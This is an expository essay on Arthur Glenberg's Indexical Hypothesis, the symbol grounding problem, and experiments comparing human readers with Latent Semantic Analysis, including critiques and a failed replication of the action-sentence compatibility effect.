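# Arthur Glenberg's Indexical Hypothesis and the argument it gives against language models

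## The symbol grounding problem and Glenberg's view of meaning as possible action

Arthur Glenberg is a psychologist who argues that people understand language through their bodies, and that understanding a sentence means grasping what someone could do in the situation it describes. He developed the idea at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in the 1990s, first as a theory of memory and then, with David Robertson and Michael Kaschak, as a theory of sentence understanding called the Indexical Hypothesis. *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (Glenberg and Robertson, 2000) used it to argue against computer models that derive the meanings of words from text alone. Those models were tiny by later standards, but large language models also learn mostly from text, and in 2023 Glenberg and Cameron Jones, then a doctoral student in cognitive science, applied the same objection to them. In The Conversation's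 *It takes a body to understand the world*, they wrote that GPT-3 and its successors will not understand language as people do without a humanlike body, senses, purposes and ways of life. The wider dispute continues. *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026) describes a team of neuroscientists who make a case for embodied AI in the journal *Neuron*.

### The dictionary and the room

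Glenberg's argument starts from what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined someone who must learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner goes from entry to entry without finding out what any of the words are about. The task is very hard but possible for someone who already speaks another language. Codebreakers do something similar by drawing on their own language and their experience of the world. A learner with no first language has nothing to draw on, and Harnad thought that case impossible. He added in a note that the entire body of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. The same reasoning applies to the training text of a modern language model.

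Glenberg and Robertson retell the story with a traveller who lands at a foreign airport and tries to read a sign using only a dictionary in the local language. They conclude that the traveller will never work out any of the words. By Harnad's reasoning, that is too strong, because an adult who has a first language might, with enough text and patience, decipher the sign as a codebreaker would. The argument requires a learner who does not already know a language.

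Both versions build on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room, following English rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese characters so well that people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers. He would still understand no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that the program doesn't give the computer any understanding either.

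Harnad demanded grounding only for a theory of how minds work, since minds plainly have symbols that mean something to their owners. He wrote that an engineer who only wants a machine to perform well has no reason to require that its symbols mean anything to it, though he suspected that grounding them might improve performance, especially in robots and machine vision.

### Harnad's solution

Harnad proposed to build symbols up from the senses. A person looking at two horses can tell them apart and can also recognise each as a horse. To explain the first ability, Harnad supposed that the mind keeps iconic representations, which are inner analogues of the shapes that the horses cast on the retina. Comparing two of these shows how much they differ. Because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys shade into one another, recognition also requires categorical representations, which are icons filtered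 down to the features that reliably separate horses from the things one might confuse with them. People learn most of these filters from experience, and Harnad thought a neural network, corrected whenever it gave the wrong name, was a good candidate for the mechanism.

The name "horse" is then causally connected to horses through sight. If "stripes" is connected to stripes in the same way, a learner can acquire "zebra" from words alone, as "horse" plus "stripes", and could recognize a zebra the first time they saw one. On this account, most of a language can be learned from dictionary definitions once a basic stock of words has been grounded by other means.

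### Word meanings computed from text

How small could that basic stock be? Very small, according to the psychologists Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, whose Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA) became Glenberg's main target. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, took samples from 30,473 articles of a young people's encyclopedia, 4.6 million words in all. They drew up a table with a row for each of 60,768 words and a column for each article, and entered in every cell the number of times the word occurred in the article. Then they replaced each count $f$ with

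$$\frac{\ln(1+f)}{H}, \qquad H = -\sum p \log p,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the word, a measure of how evenly its occurrences are spread over the articles. The logarithm makes a tenth occurrence in one article count for less than the first. Dividing by the entropy shrinks the entries for words such as "the", which turn up everywhere and so give little clue to the subject of any one article.

The next step does most of the work. Singular value decomposition, a relative of factor analysis, re-describes the table in terms of a set of underlying dimensions, ranked by how much of the variation in the table each accounts for. Landauer and Dumais kept about 300 of them and threw the rest away, so that each word became a list of 300 numbers, a vector. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

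$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the words have nothing to do with each other. For a sentence, they took the average of the vectors of its words. Word order plays no part in this, so "the child lifted the chair" and "the chair lifted the child" come out identical.

Landauer and Dumais use an example of three houses to explain why discarding information can help. Someone on a hill estimates that house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 apart. If a listener then learns that all three stand on one straight road, the estimates cannot all be right, and the listener can improve them together, to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Representing 60,000 words in only 300 dimensions improves the estimates of their similarity in the same way, because the estimates have to fit together. "Gears" and "brakes"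 may seldom appear in the same passage, but both appear with "cars", so reducing the number of dimensions brings them closer together.

Landauer and Dumais tested LSA's vectors on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, choosing for each the answer with the highest cosine to the problem word. LSA got 64.4% right, and applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. LSA's score depended heavily on the number of dimensions. Corrected for guessing, it was 52.5% in the best runs, which used around 300 dimensions, and 16% with no reduction.

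Landauer and Dumais thought the result mattered beyond the score because it might help explain how children learn words so quickly. American seventh-graders learn some 10 to 15 new words a day, yet they should learn fewer than three from their daily reading. The paper's title refers to Plato's question of how people come to know so much more than experience seems to teach them. Landauer and Dumais calculated that about three quarters of LSA's knowledge of a word came from passages that did not contain it, since every new passage slightly changes the whole system of similarities. A general-purpose learner could therefore learn a great deal from little evidence, with no inborn knowledge of language. The cautious reading of the result is that ordinary usage contains much of the information needed for a vocabulary test. Landauer and Dumais also proposed a radical reading, in which the mechanism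 is "a possible theory about all human knowledge acquisition", and Glenberg and Robertson set out to refute it.

A similar model, the Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL), slides a ten-word window along a text and scores each pair of words in it by how close together they are. Lund and Burgess (1996), in *Producing high-dimensional semantic spaces from lexical co-occurrence*, ran it on messages from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

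Landauer and Dumais agreed that words must touch reality at least occasionally. But they suggested that if text has already placed "rabbit" near "animal", "furry" and "ears", a few encounters with the word in the presence of a rabbit may be enough to settle what it refers to. One could even add pictures to LSA's table as extra columns and mark, in the row for "rabbit", which ones show rabbits. Glenberg and Robertson reply that somebody has to know which pictures those are, and that this ability is what needs explaining. The reply is fair, though Landauer and Dumais had already conceded that LSA does not explain how anyone picks an object out of a scene.

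### Giving up arbitrary symbols

LSA and Harnad's scheme both use arbitrary symbols. The words, or the mental symbols that stand for them, don't resemble the things they refer to, so something must connect the two. In *What memory is for*, Glenberg (1997) doubted that anything could. Drawing on the linguist George Lakoff, he argued that a symbol for horses would need a category with sharp boundaries, one that includes every horse and excludes zebras and perhaps ponies, but the categories people use have fuzzy edges. He also drew on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's result that any system of relations among symbols fits many different sets of things equally well, just as one equation can describe both a spring and an electrical circuit. The relations alone therefore can't determine what the symbols refer to.

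Putnam's point is a strong objection to a theory in which meaning consists only of relations between words. It is a much weaker objection to Harnad, because he connects basic names such as "horse" to detectors that respond to actual horses. Glenberg's disagreement with that kind of theory is clearer from what he proposed in place of the symbols.

Glenberg started from the affordance, the psychologist James J. Gibson's term for an action that an environment makes possible for an animal. A flat, rigid, knee-high surface affords sitting, and since knee-high for a child is not knee-high for an adult, the affordance depends on both the surface and the body. Glenberg and Robertson give the example of a chair, which affords sitting to creatures built like people but not to elephants. It also affords protection from a snarling dog to an adult who can lift it and hold it out in front, but not to a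 small child who can't.

Gibson held that animals perceive affordances directly, without working them out. Whether they do is still in dispute, according to the entry on affordances in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Glenberg and Robertson depart from Gibson in a footnote, where they write that affordances need not be directly perceived and that people can at the very least learn to detect new ones. This matters for a theory of language because someone reading about a chair usually has no such chair in view, and must get its affordances from memory or not at all.

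### What memory is for

Glenberg's 1997 paper set out the general theory. He complained that psychologists had studied memory as if its purpose were memorising. He supposed instead that memory evolved to help a vulnerable body act in a dangerous, three-dimensional world. From this he argued that the meaning of a thing for a particular person is "what that person can do with the object, event, or sentence".

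For Glenberg, part of the meaning of the cup on his desk comes from what he can see: how far he must reach, how his fingers will fit the handle, and how hard he will have to lift. The rest comes from remembering that he has poured coffee into it and drunk from it before, which makes it his cup. Similarly, a walker on a track through the woods can see from the layout of rocks and soil where a body of that size can step, but only memory can make the track the path home. Glenberg calls this combination of perception and memory "mesh". He thought the two can mesh because both are patterns of action, and a body can carry out only some combinations of actions.

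In their later summary of this theory, Glenberg and Robertson say that the meaning of a situation for an individual is the coordinated set of actions available to that individual, which depends on the individual's body, learning and goals. A chair on display in a museum is as easy to sit on as any other, but visitors have learned not to sit on it. The same chair is a seat to someone who is tired and a step to someone changing a light bulb.

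Glenberg used a Coke bottle to explain how his view of meaning differs from a theory of associations. A person can drink from the bottle, hit someone with it, prop a door open with it or put flowers in it. According to Glenberg, the neural networks of the time could have learned that the bottle is a chair as easily as that it is a weapon, because they recorded only which things had occurred together in their training. People immediately reject the idea that it is a chair because its shape and weight rule that out, even if no one has ever raised the question.

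As evidence, Glenberg cited other researchers' experiments in which the body affects apparently mental tasks. In one, by Roberta Klatzky and colleagues, people learned to make hand shapes, such as a pinch, on cue. They then decided faster that "aim a dart" makes sense when given the cue for a pinch. The advantage disappeared when people had learned to respond to the cue by saying "pinch" instead of making the shape. This is good evidence that people use knowledge of movement when judging whether a phrase makes sense, but it falls well short of showing that the phrase's meaning *is* a possible movement. Glenberg called his proposal a sketch, not yet a fully testable theory.

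Glenberg and Harnad both wanted representations whose form depends on the thing represented, and Glenberg cites Harnad in support of this. They differ on how simple meanings combine into complex ones and on what grounds the simple ones. Harnad's zebra is a horse with stripes added by a rule that doesn't depend on what horses or stripes are like. Glenberg borrows a counterexample from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. If you imagine a ball, give it yellow and white stripes, and then let the air out, the stripes sag with the ball without any added rule about stripes. Harnad grounds a word in the ability to recognise things and leaves motor skills to a note, assuming the sensory account would carry over, while Glenberg grounds a word in the ability to act on things. For Harnad, a machine that never mistook a mule for a horse would have the beginnings of the word "horse", but for Glenberg it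 would still lack what a person knows about horses, including how to get onto one and that it may kick someone standing behind it.

Glenberg anticipated some objections. If meaning depends on the body, people with different bodies must understand the world differently. He accepted this: a low seat may be a chair for a child but not for the child's grandfather. He thought human bodies are alike enough for most meanings to be shared. He had more trouble with things nobody can act on, such as a beautiful sunset. He answered that a sunset suggests actions in keeping with warmth, relaxation and a good beer. This answer is weak, because if any mood that goes with a sight may count as a set of possible actions, it is hard to say what would not count.

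Words are arbitrary, so even if the mind holds rich patterns of action for chairs, something has to lead from the sound "chair" to those patterns. Harnad had proposed that networks could make this link by learning names through correction. Glenberg called it a deep problem and said he did not intend to address it then. Two years later, he and Robertson proposed the Indexical Hypothesis, which says that readers tie words to things before they work out what a body could do with them.

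## How a sentence is understood: indexing, affordances and mesh

*Constructing Meaning* (Kaschak and Glenberg, 2000) uses the sentence "Lyn pushed the apple through the crevice using a crutch" to explain the three processes of the Indexical Hypothesis: indexing, deriving affordances, and mesh. Few readers can have seen or done what the sentence describes, yet it is easy to understand.

Indexing ties each word or phrase to a thing. If Lyn and a crutch are in the room, the listener can tie the words to them directly. Usually they aren't, so the listener ties the words to what Barsalou calls perceptual symbols, mental representations that keep some of the form of the perceptions they came from. Having a perceptual symbol of a crutch is more like picturing a crutch than like knowing a definition of one.

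The listener then derives the affordances of these things. An adult can lean on a crutch to walk, hit something with it, or poke it into a narrow gap. Someone with an injured leg will think first of walking, and someone trying to reach into a gap will notice that the crutch is long and thin.

Mesh combines the affordances into an action that somebody could carry out. The sentence about Lyn makes sense because she can hold a crutch and jab with it, and an apple in a crevice will move if something stiff presses on it. If a thread replaces the crutch, the grammar stays the same and the reader can index every word just as easily. But the sentence is harder to understand, because a thread goes slack when anyone pushes with it, so its usual affordances don't combine with pushing. A reader might make sense of the sentence by supposing that Lyn had soaked the thread in glue and let it set, which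 would give the thread an affordance it normally lacks.

The processes don't run in strict order. Mesh begins as soon as the reader has affordances for Lyn and the apple, before reading about the crutch, and a change in how the reader parses the sentence changes the imagined event. In a real conversation or story, much of this processing happens before the sentence, because earlier sentences have introduced Lyn and her crutch and explained what she is trying to do.

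Grammar guides mesh by putting people and things in the right relations, so that Lyn manipulates the crutch and not the reverse, and by indicating the general kind of scene. For the second role, Kaschak and Glenberg draw on the linguist Adele Goldberg, who argued that sentence patterns have meanings of their own. The transitive pattern of "Mike kicked the toy" means that X acts on Y, and the double-object pattern of "Mike gave David a toy" means that X transfers Y to Z. Goldberg's evidence includes sentences such as "Art sneezed the foam off his beer". Probably no one has stored a special sense of "sneeze" that means moving something by sneezing. The pattern supplies the movement, and the reader only has to see how a sneeze could cause it.

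### Learning to use a compass

Glenberg and Robertson tested the hypothesis in *Indexical Understanding of Instructions* (1999) by teaching people to find landmarks on a map with a compass. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, in *Embodied cognition and linguistic comprehension*, describes four groups. One only listened to the instructions, and another listened and read along. The other two listened while looking at pictures of the compass and map. One of these also had the important parts pointed out as the instructions mentioned them, so its members could index. Everyone then took a verbal test and used a real compass to find new landmarks.

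People who had only listened did worst on both tests. Those who had read along did about as well on the verbal test as the indexing group, who had the parts pointed out to them. The readers were slower than the indexing group when they used the compass but, according to Weiskopf, made no more errors, although they had never seen the equipment before.

In the commentary *Anchoring language in reality*, Ohlsson (1999) took the experiment to show that people need indexing to make verbal instructions clear enough to carry out. That conclusion is too strong if the readers really made no more errors. Pointing made people faster, but they did the task about as accurately with text alone. Glenberg could answer that the readers indexed too, by tying the words to perceptual symbols of compasses and maps they already knew. The theory allows for this, but then almost any good performance by readers would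 fit the theory.

The group that saw the pictures without any pointing did only slightly better on the verbal test than people who had just listened, and they were as slow and made as many errors with the compass. Weiskopf finds this hard to reconcile with embodied theories, on which seeing the objects should help. The result is weaker evidence against the Indexical Hypothesis, because a picture of a compass doesn't show a novice which part a phrase refers to.

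### Invented verbs

Kaschak and Glenberg then studied single sentences containing innovative denominal verbs, which are verbs newly made from nouns, such as "to crutch". Since "to crutch" has no settled meaning, a reader has to construct one from the grammar, the context and what they know about crutches.

Their first two experiments showed that grammar contributes to how a sentence is understood. Students read pairs such as "Lyn crutched Tom her apple so he wouldn't starve" and "Lyn crutched her apple so Tom wouldn't starve", and chose the sentence that more strongly implied that Tom got the apple. They chose the first form, called the double-object form, 80% of the time, compared with 92% for pairs with ordinary verbs such as "bought". In the second experiment, students read a short story before each sentence, then paraphrased the sentence and defined the verb. They mentioned a transfer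 more often after the double-object form, but the gap was smaller (65% compared with 52% in the paraphrases), probably because the stories already suggested a transfer.

A sentence pattern that means transfer doesn't specify how the transfer happens, and the third experiment tested whether readers need to work that out. Thirty-six students read twelve short stories on a computer, pressing a key to bring up each sentence. In one, Rachel has to take a scientist his mail, which includes three boxes too large for her to carry. She notices an office chair. The chair has four good wheels in the afforded version and none in the nonafforded version, where they are missing. The last sentence was either "Rachel brought the scientist his mail" or "Rachel chaired the scientist his mail". Kaschak and Glenberg predicted that missing wheels would slow readers with both verbs, but more with the invented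 one. A reader can accept that Rachel "brought" the mail without knowing how, but to understand "chaired" they have to work out how she could use the chair to move it.

| Verb in the last sentence | Reading time, afforded | Reading time, nonafforded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ("brought") | 2.37 s | 2.83 s | 0.46 s |
| Invented ("chaired") | 3.21 s | 4.31 s | 1.10 s |

Both predictions held. The invented verbs took longer to read anyway, but the slowdown was larger for them even in proportion to reading time, at about 34% against 19%. The general effect of affordances was strong whether Kaschak and Glenberg analysed the results by participant or by story. The extra effect for invented verbs was significant by participant but not by story (p = .077), so it is less certain to hold for a new set of stories. With only twelve stories, the analysis by story had little power.

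A strength of the design is that the two versions of Rachel's story differ by a single word, "good" or "missing". A loose association between that word and "chaired" seems unlikely to slow a reader by more than a second. The natural explanation is that readers knew a chair without wheels is hard to push and used that knowledge when they reached the verb.

In the fourth experiment, Kaschak and Glenberg asked whether readers derive the particular affordance that a story requires. They wrote pairs of stories that used the same object differently. In one story of a pair, Lyn boasts to Tom, a baseball pitcher, that she can hit anything with anything, and proves it by hitting an apple with her crutch. In the other, she and Tom are in neighbouring prison cells. Tom is starving, and she uses the crutch to push a piece of apple through a crack in a three-foot wall. The baseball story requires a sturdy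 crutch and the prison story a long one. After each story, the students judged as quickly as they could whether a statement such as "The crutch is sturdy" or "The crutch is long" was true. Other statements named the thing people most often associate with the object, such as that a crutch can help with injuries.

The fifty students took about 2.4 seconds to confirm the property that mattered in the story, compared with 2.7 for the property that mattered only in the other story and 3.0 for the common association. Since "sturdy" was the important property in one story and the unimportant one in the other, differences in how easy the statements were can't explain the result. Kaschak and Glenberg also used LSA, the model Glenberg was arguing against, to check whether the important properties were more closely linked to the words of the stories, and found that they weren't. The average cosine between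 property and story was .06 for the important properties, .05 for the unimportant ones and .14 for the common associations, which the students confirmed most slowly.

The experiment's weakness is its materials. Error rates were above 25% for half of the 36 stories, partly because some statements were true in one story and false in its partner. For example, "The mouse can eat cheese" is false if the mouse is a toy. When Kaschak and Glenberg dropped the nine worst pairs, responses were still faster for the important property than for the unimportant one (2.26 seconds against 2.85). The important property's advantage over the common association shrank and was no longer significant (p = .06 by participants and .09 by stories). The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a reader's idea of a crutch changes with what someone is doing with it, but weaker evidence that the needed property comes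 to mind faster than the most familiar one.

### Sentences and arm movements

None of these experiments measured the body's role in understanding. Glenberg and Kaschak tried to do so in *Grounding Language in Action* (2002), which reported the action-sentence compatibility effect. People moved a hand toward or away from themselves to press a button indicating whether a sentence made sense. They were faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved toward themselves after "Andy delivered the pizza to you". In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or about 9% of the response time. It became one of the best-known results in the field, but it did not replicate. In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021), Morey, Kaschak, Glenberg and colleagues tested a later version of the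 task, with spoken sentences, in 18 laboratories. They decided in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter. The analysis included 1,278 people, and no laboratory found a reliable effect. For native English speakers, the average effect was within about half a percent of zero.

This failure weakens the evidence from the compatibility effect and from later studies that relied on similar tasks. As Morey and colleagues point out, it has no clear bearing on experiments that use other methods, or on brain-imaging studies that find activity in motor areas when people process language. It also doesn't affect the results about Rachel's chair and Lyn's crutch, which depend on what readers know about objects rather than on their own movements. But those results can't show that understanding a sentence engages the system that moves the arm, as the compatibility effect was supposed to do.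 Glenberg has not given up the wider claim. He co-wrote a later review of the behavioural evidence with Körner, Castillo and colleagues, *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023), which holds that sensorimotor experience influences language processing. This is a weaker claim than his original one, because experience can influence how people process language without being what the language means.

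### What the theory leaves unspecified

Glenberg called his 1997 theory a sketch, and mesh is still the least developed part of the Indexical Hypothesis. There is no procedure for calculating whether two affordances will mesh. Kaschak and Glenberg relied on common sense to write stories in which affordances would or wouldn't mesh, and had 40 people rate how important each property was to the action. A critic can fairly say that the theory should have predicted what the raters judged from their knowledge of crutches.

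Kaschak and Glenberg made the theory more specific by proposing that the sentence pattern indicates a scene, and that the scene determines which affordances matter. This let them predict that the same fact about a crutch would come to mind faster after one story than after another. They acknowledged that they had tested only two sentence patterns, and that readers might have been responding to the presence of a recipient such as Tom rather than to the whole pattern. Weiskopf says the rival view, that people translate sentences into an abstract mental code separate from perception and action, is no better specified. He describes both views as loose families of models, and says experiments can only decide between more detailed models.

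He also raises a problem about relevance. A person can do countless things with a crutch, and a mental image of one contains countless details. To see that it will push an apple through a wall, Lyn has to attend to its length and ignore its colour. Having an image instead of a string of symbols doesn't explain how anyone selects the right details and draws the right conclusions from them. Kaschak and Glenberg would say that people use the goal in the sentence to select the details. That plausibly describes what people do, but it doesn't yet give a mechanism for how they do it.

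### Whether understanding requires simulation

Weiskopf's main objection is that people can understand a sentence without imagining the action. He accepts that understanding may sometimes use a simulation of the scene, but not that it is one or requires one. One of his examples is a sentence from Glenberg and Robertson's later experiments, about a man called Adam who uses a ham sandwich to chisel ice off his windshield. People rate the sentence as making very little sense, but anyone who reads it can infer that Adam used something to remove the ice, and that the sandwich must have been the kind of thing that can chisel ice. Weiskopf thinks that being able to draw such inferences from the words and grammar is enough for understanding. Similarly, someone who hears "The dax was sleeping on the bed" knows that a dax is a living creature without knowing what one looks like.

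The sandwich example is less damaging than it seems. A reader who concludes that the sandwich must have been pretty hard, perhaps frozen, has found an affordance that makes the action possible, as the reader of the thread sentence does with the glue, and the sentence then makes more sense. Kaschak and Glenberg also claim only that understanding becomes slow and unsuccessful when mesh fails, not that it disappears entirely. The dax example is harder for them because a listener who can't picture the animal, or say what anyone could do with it, has still learned something true from the sentence. It would be odd to deny that the listener understood most of it.

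In another example, Weiskopf compares a man who stood on the corner with a man who waited there. The two scenes look the same, but only the second man must have been waiting for something. This is a good objection to the idea that meanings are mental pictures, but it is weak against Glenberg's theory because that theory makes goals part of what a situation means to a person.

The objection that seems to me to do the most damage would apply even if every experiment had worked perfectly.

 

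Weiskopf distinguishes the information a person has from the form in which the mind stores it. A picture, a mime and a sentence can all convey that the cat is asleep. A reader could likewise know that a chair without wheels is hard to push either by simulating the push or by storing that fact in an abstract code and reasoning from it. Either reader would slow down at "Rachel chaired the scientist his mail". The reading times show that people use knowledge of what bodies can do with things, but not that this knowledge takes the form of possible movements, as Glenberg's argument requires. Weiskopf concludes that a creature that could hardly move, but could watch and reason well, might learn what a chair is by observing how people sit.

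Weiskopf and Glenberg disagree partly about what counts as understanding. The people who read the compass instructions understood them as well as those who had the parts pointed out if understanding is measured by the verbal test, but not if it is measured by how quickly they could use a compass. Weiskopf prefers the narrower notion because it separates grasping what a sentence says from judging whether the scene is plausible or easy to picture. Glenberg's broader notion, which includes being able to act on the instructions, is closer to what a teacher wants from someone who has just read them.

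### Truth and democracy

Kaschak and Glenberg recognise that abstract words are harder for a theory built on action than easy cases like crutches and chairs, and they offer several ways to deal with them. They follow Barsalou on "truth". Someone hears "The airplane is in the sky", simulates the scene, looks up, and finds that the simulation matches what they see. The concept of truth comes from consciously applying this procedure. They follow Lakoff on logic, who traced the principle "p or not-p, but not both" to experience with containers, since a thing can be inside a container or outside it but not both. They suggest that understanding "democracy" begins with particular experiences, such as watching a parent cast a ballot, and grows as examples accumulate, much as a full understanding of chairs has to include dining chairs and beanbags.

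The account of truth works best for statements that someone can check by looking. It is much less clear what a person would simulate, or what they would compare the simulation with, to understand that there is no largest prime number. "Democracy" is hard to explain through the act of voting, because people also vote in one-party states. A child who watched both kinds of election might see the same actions, and the difference lies in what would happen if the government lost. Explaining that difference to the child would take a lot of language, and Kaschak and Glenberg don't show how that language would itself be grounded in action.

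They proposed these answers but did not test them. The 2002 study seemed to provide some evidence, because the compatibility effect also appeared with transfers of information, as in "You radioed the message to the policeman". But the effect failed to replicate with the later version of the task, so that result gives little support to the theory's account of abstract language.

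## The experiments and the argument against meaning from word statistics

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson compared readers with LSA by giving both the same short stories, whereas the studies of Rachel's chair and Lyn's crutch compared readers only with other readers. In one story, Mike is walking into a freezing wind and has to cover his face to avoid frostbite. He can't afford a scarf, so he goes into a shop and buys a newspaper to use instead. In a second version he buys a matchbook, and in a third a ski mask. The newspaper and the ski mask can both cover a face, but the matchbook can't. LSA also links "ski mask" closely to "face", and Glenberg and Robertson call this the related version.

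### Newspapers and matchbooks

Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 such scenarios so that LSA would score the afforded and nonafforded versions alike. Their first measure was the cosine between the final sentence and the sentences that set the scene. This cosine could hardly differ between versions, because LSA averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence and the versions differ by only a word or two. So they added a second measure, the cosine between the word for the goal ("face") and the word for the object ("newspaper"). Then 24 psychology students rated how much sense each final sentence made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible).

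| Version | Cosine, sentence to setting | Cosine, object to goal | Sensibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afforded (newspaper) | .42 | .06 | 4.32 |
| Nonafforded (matchbook) | .43 | .06 | 1.31 |
| Related (ski mask) | .43 | .25 | 6.10 |

The students also rated how easily they could imagine each action. The ratings in the table come from those who judged sensibility first. Those who imagined the actions first rated the afforded and nonafforded sentences slightly further apart, at 4.84 and 1.19. Within each type of sentence, ease of imagining correlated with sensibility at .90 to .96. No correlation between LSA's cosines and sensibility was significant, but with 18 sentences of each type, a correlation had to reach about .47 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

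Because Glenberg and Robertson chose sentences with equal cosines, LSA was bound to fail their test. This is a legitimate way to show that a high cosine and good sense are different things, since some sentences with a high cosine and little sense are enough. It can't show how common such sentences are in ordinary prose, where Landauer and Dumais had found that cosines between successive sentences predict how well people understand a text. LSA also agrees with the ratings in one comparison in the table. The ski mask has a higher cosine with "face" than the newspaper does, and people rate it as more sensible. Glenberg and Robertson attribute the difference in ratings to personal experience, since someone who has seen a newspaper tear in the wind will doubt that Mike's plan can work, but familiar association would explain it equally well.

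Glenberg and Robertson don't think the students already knew that newspapers make passable scarves. Glenberg and Robertson had tried to invent uses that they had rarely or never come across, and a cosine of .06 suggests that "newspaper" and "scarf" seldom appear in similar contexts. The students are therefore unlikely to have stored the fact itself, but they could still have known that newspapers are large and floppy and matchbooks small, and worked out the answer from that.

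It is less clear what the students were rating. They may have given the matchbook a low score because they were judging Mike's plan rather than the sentence, as with Weiskopf's ham sandwich. In *Understanding is not simulating*, Weiskopf treats this as a real dispute about which processes are part of understanding a sentence and which come afterwards. The ratings can't settle whether simulating the action is part of understanding or follows it, because they would be the same either way.

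The philosopher Fred Adams accused embodied theories of implying an implausible test of which sentences are meaningful. *In defence of embodied cognition*, a reply to Adams, accepts that these theories may have to treat comprehension as a matter of degree. A defender of Glenberg might borrow that idea, which would fit the ratings of 1.31, 4.32 and 6.10. But it would also mean that a reader who sees exactly why the matchbook is useless has barely understood the sentence about it.

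### Tiles and invented verbs

The second experiment, with 40 students and 17 new scenarios, used every object in both afforded and nonafforded sentences, because matchbooks might simply seem sillier in a story than newspapers. In one scenario, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. She can push a broom into the air to get gum off a ceiling tile, or get down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off a floor tile. Exchanging the tiles makes both actions absurd. Each student saw only one version of a scenario, so nobody could compare its sensible and absurd versions. The average cosines were .31 for afforded sentences and .30 for nonafforded ones. The sensibility ratings, again from students who judged sensibility first, were 5.34 and 2.25.

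LSA did a little better here. Among the nonafforded sentences, its cosines had a significant correlation of .49 with sensibility, so the sentences that LSA placed closer to their settings also seemed less absurd to people. Among the afforded sentences, the correlation was −.08. Glenberg and Robertson report the .49 correlation without explaining it. LSA still could not tell the afforded sentences from the nonafforded ones.

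The third experiment used invented verbs, existing verbs with a new sense, and ordinary verbs. There were six sentences of each kind, and 42 students rated and paraphrased them. The invented verbs were of the kind that Kaschak and Glenberg also studied. In the afforded version of one example, Sebastian is reading *Newsweek* when a fly starts to buzz around the room. He rolls up the magazine and waits, the fly settles on the coffee table, and "he magazined it". In the nonafforded version, he reads in *Newsweek* about burglaries, buys an alarm, and wakes one evening to hear it buzzing, and it is the alarm that he "magazined". In an example of an existing verb with a new sense, Lori "booked the leg" either when a table with one short leg stood next to a pile of hardcovers or after she banged her own leg while looking for a textbook. The ordinary verbs, such as "slimed", always appeared in a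 suitable context.

| Verb | Context | LSA cosine | Sensibility rating | Paraphrases with the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ("slimed") | afforded | .33 | 5.67 | 99% |
| New sense ("booked") | afforded | .47 | 3.78 | 96% |
| New sense ("booked") | nonafforded | .46 | 2.29 | 13% |
| New verb ("magazined") | afforded | .45 | 4.12 | 96% |
| New verb ("magazined") | nonafforded | .47 | 2.06 | 32% |

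The paraphrases are better evidence than any of the ratings, because they show what readers took the sentence to mean and not just whether they approved of it. Nearly everyone understood "magazined", a word in no dictionary, when the story had a fly on the table, but most people did not arrive at that meaning when the story had a burglar alarm. The scoring exaggerates the difference somewhat, since readers who found another sensible meaning in the burglar alarm story also scored zero. Even so, knowing what a magazine can do to a fly evidently helped readers work out what the verb meant.

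Glenberg and Robertson overinterpret another result. In the afforded contexts, LSA's cosines correlated with sensibility at −.55, the reverse of what LSA predicts. But that correlation pools all three kinds of verb. The ordinary verbs happened to have the lowest cosines, and people rated them the most sensible. This alone could produce the negative correlation, even if cosines were unrelated to sensibility within each kind of verb. The correlation for nonafforded contexts, −.47, doesn't have this problem, but it comes from 12 sentences and was not significant.

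### Why LSA failed

Glenberg and Robertson anticipated several defences of LSA. One was that they had used the wrong number of dimensions, a choice that had greatly affected LSA's results on the synonym test. They had used up to 419, so they recalculated the cosines for two of the scenarios with 50, 100 and 200. The values changed a great deal, but the order of the afforded and nonafforded versions did not. Another defence was that they had chosen the wrong texts. Most of their cosines came from a broad collection of novels, newspaper articles and other reading, so they also tried LSA's encyclopedia on a subject it covers well. After a sentence introducing classical conditioning as a way to induce learning, they compared two continuations. The first said that the procedure pairs two types of stimuli, and the second said that it pairs "two types of Pavlov". The cosine was .36 for the first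 and .38 for the second.

The Pavlov example is the paper's most damaging evidence against LSA, but it has nothing to do with bodies, since a reader can see that Pavlov doesn't come in types without simulating an action. A simpler explanation for LSA's error is that it averages words without regard to grammar, so a word on the right topic raises the score wherever it appears in the sentence. Landauer and Dumais had already listed this among LSA's handicaps, along with its lack of any evidence linking words to objects, events or a person's own intended actions. Either handicap could explain why LSA fails on Kate's tiles, and the experiments don't separate them.

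Curt Burgess, one of the psychologists behind HAL, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (Burgess, 2000). He objected that Glenberg and Robertson had tested LSA without giving it the experience that their human participants had. He also argued that LSA models how the mind represents words, but they had tested it as a model of how people process sentences. Like a dictionary entry, a vector for "newspaper" is something for a process to work on, so on this view LSA can't be faulted for failing to understand sentences by itself.

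The second objection is a fair defence of HAL, as Glenberg and Robertson concede, because Burgess had claimed only that it accounts for word meaning. Glenberg and Robertson also took all their cosines from LSA, so they did not test HAL. The objection is a weaker defence of LSA. Landauer had said that both models represent the "combination of word meanings", and he and Dumais had used averaged vectors to measure the coherence of whole passages, so it was fair to test that claim.

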